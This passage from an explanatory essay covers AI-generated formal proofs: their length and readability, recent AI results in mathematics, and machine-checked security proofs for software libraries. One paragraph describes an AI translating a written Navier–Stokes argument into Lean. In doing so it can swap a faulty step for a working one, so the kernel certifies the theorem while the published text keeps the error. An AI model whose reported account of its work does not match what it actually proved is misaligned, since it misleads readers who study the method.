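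The blog Computational Complexity gives the name for the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human one, the "de Bruijn factor". If a page holds 40 lines, Liu's proof has about 28,000. The original Lean proof is roughly 600 times as long, Sernau's readable edition 11 times and his compact edition less than three times. (Liu can cite published theorems that the Lean versions have to prove.)

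Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that comprehensibility may largely be a matter of length, once a proof can use a shared library of known concepts. He sees complaints about unreadable AI proofs as another case of critics raising the standard after a machine has met it. A proof that repeats itself or ignores existing concepts is harder to follow, and nobody can read 17 million lines. But past a certain point, a shorter proof leaves out the structure and commentary that people need. Sernau's team made the edition intended for readers about four times as long as the compact one. Similarly, training models to be brief seemed to make their reasoning less useful to weaker readers.

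Other AI proofs from October 2026 followed the same course. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published slightly faster algorithms for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths, two standard problems in computer science. Vassilevska Williams explains in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. After AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But these were famous problems that many experts wanted to understand, and readable versions of other proofs are not guaranteed. In the same month OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article that Torres summarizes. Buzzard noted in November that nobody had run the full set of checks on many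 of them, and few of them will attract as many readers as the Riemann hypothesis.

A machine-checked proof can also lead people to trust an accompanying text that the machine did not check. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI published a written argument together with a Lean proof, but the two do not correspond. When an AI translates a written argument into Lean, it may replace a faulty step with a different one that works. Lean's kernel then certifies the theorem, but the written argument may still contain the mistake. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but someone who studies the text to learn the method could learn an error.

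Liu's proof relies only on published mathematics and does not use the Lean code, so the kernel's check does not cover it. Liu drafted it with the help of AI models and thanks a colleague for pointing out an error. Readers already know that its conclusion is true, but this is weak evidence that any particular step is correct, so they will have to check 700 pages by reading them.

### Proofs about software

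Formal proofs should suit software particularly well, because a program is already written in a precise language. The obstacle has been the labor. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, for example. In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found.

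One of these proofs concerns a library for RISC-V processors. It shows that single-threaded test programs (ones that do one thing at a time) built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Attackers often use memory errors to take control of a computer. Unlike a set of tests, the proof covers all of these inputs, and a user can rely on it without reading the code.

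The guarantee is also narrow. It does not cover longer inputs, programs that do several things at once, or programs that use the library in ways the test programs don't. A function that never causes a memory error can still return the wrong answer. For example, the sorting program that returns an empty list would pass a check for memory errors on inputs of any size.

Somebody has to specify the right answers before a proof can rule out wrong ones, and software differs most from the Riemann hypothesis in this respect. Mathematicians have agreed on what the hypothesis means for more than a century, and many experts have examined its one-line formal version. A specification for a company's new program may be long, and perhaps only its author will read it. Even programmers are poor judges of short formal conditions. In one experiment, they accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they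 were shown. A model could write the specification as well as the program and the proof, but then the user would need an explanation of the specification and a way to tell if it was wrong.

Some of what a user wants to know cannot go into a specification. In the pricing task from the previous section, a proof could establish that a program tried every price from $800 to $1,200 and reported the one with the highest predicted sales. The proof would have prevented the mistake of trying only $1,000, but it would not show that customers will behave as the program predicts.
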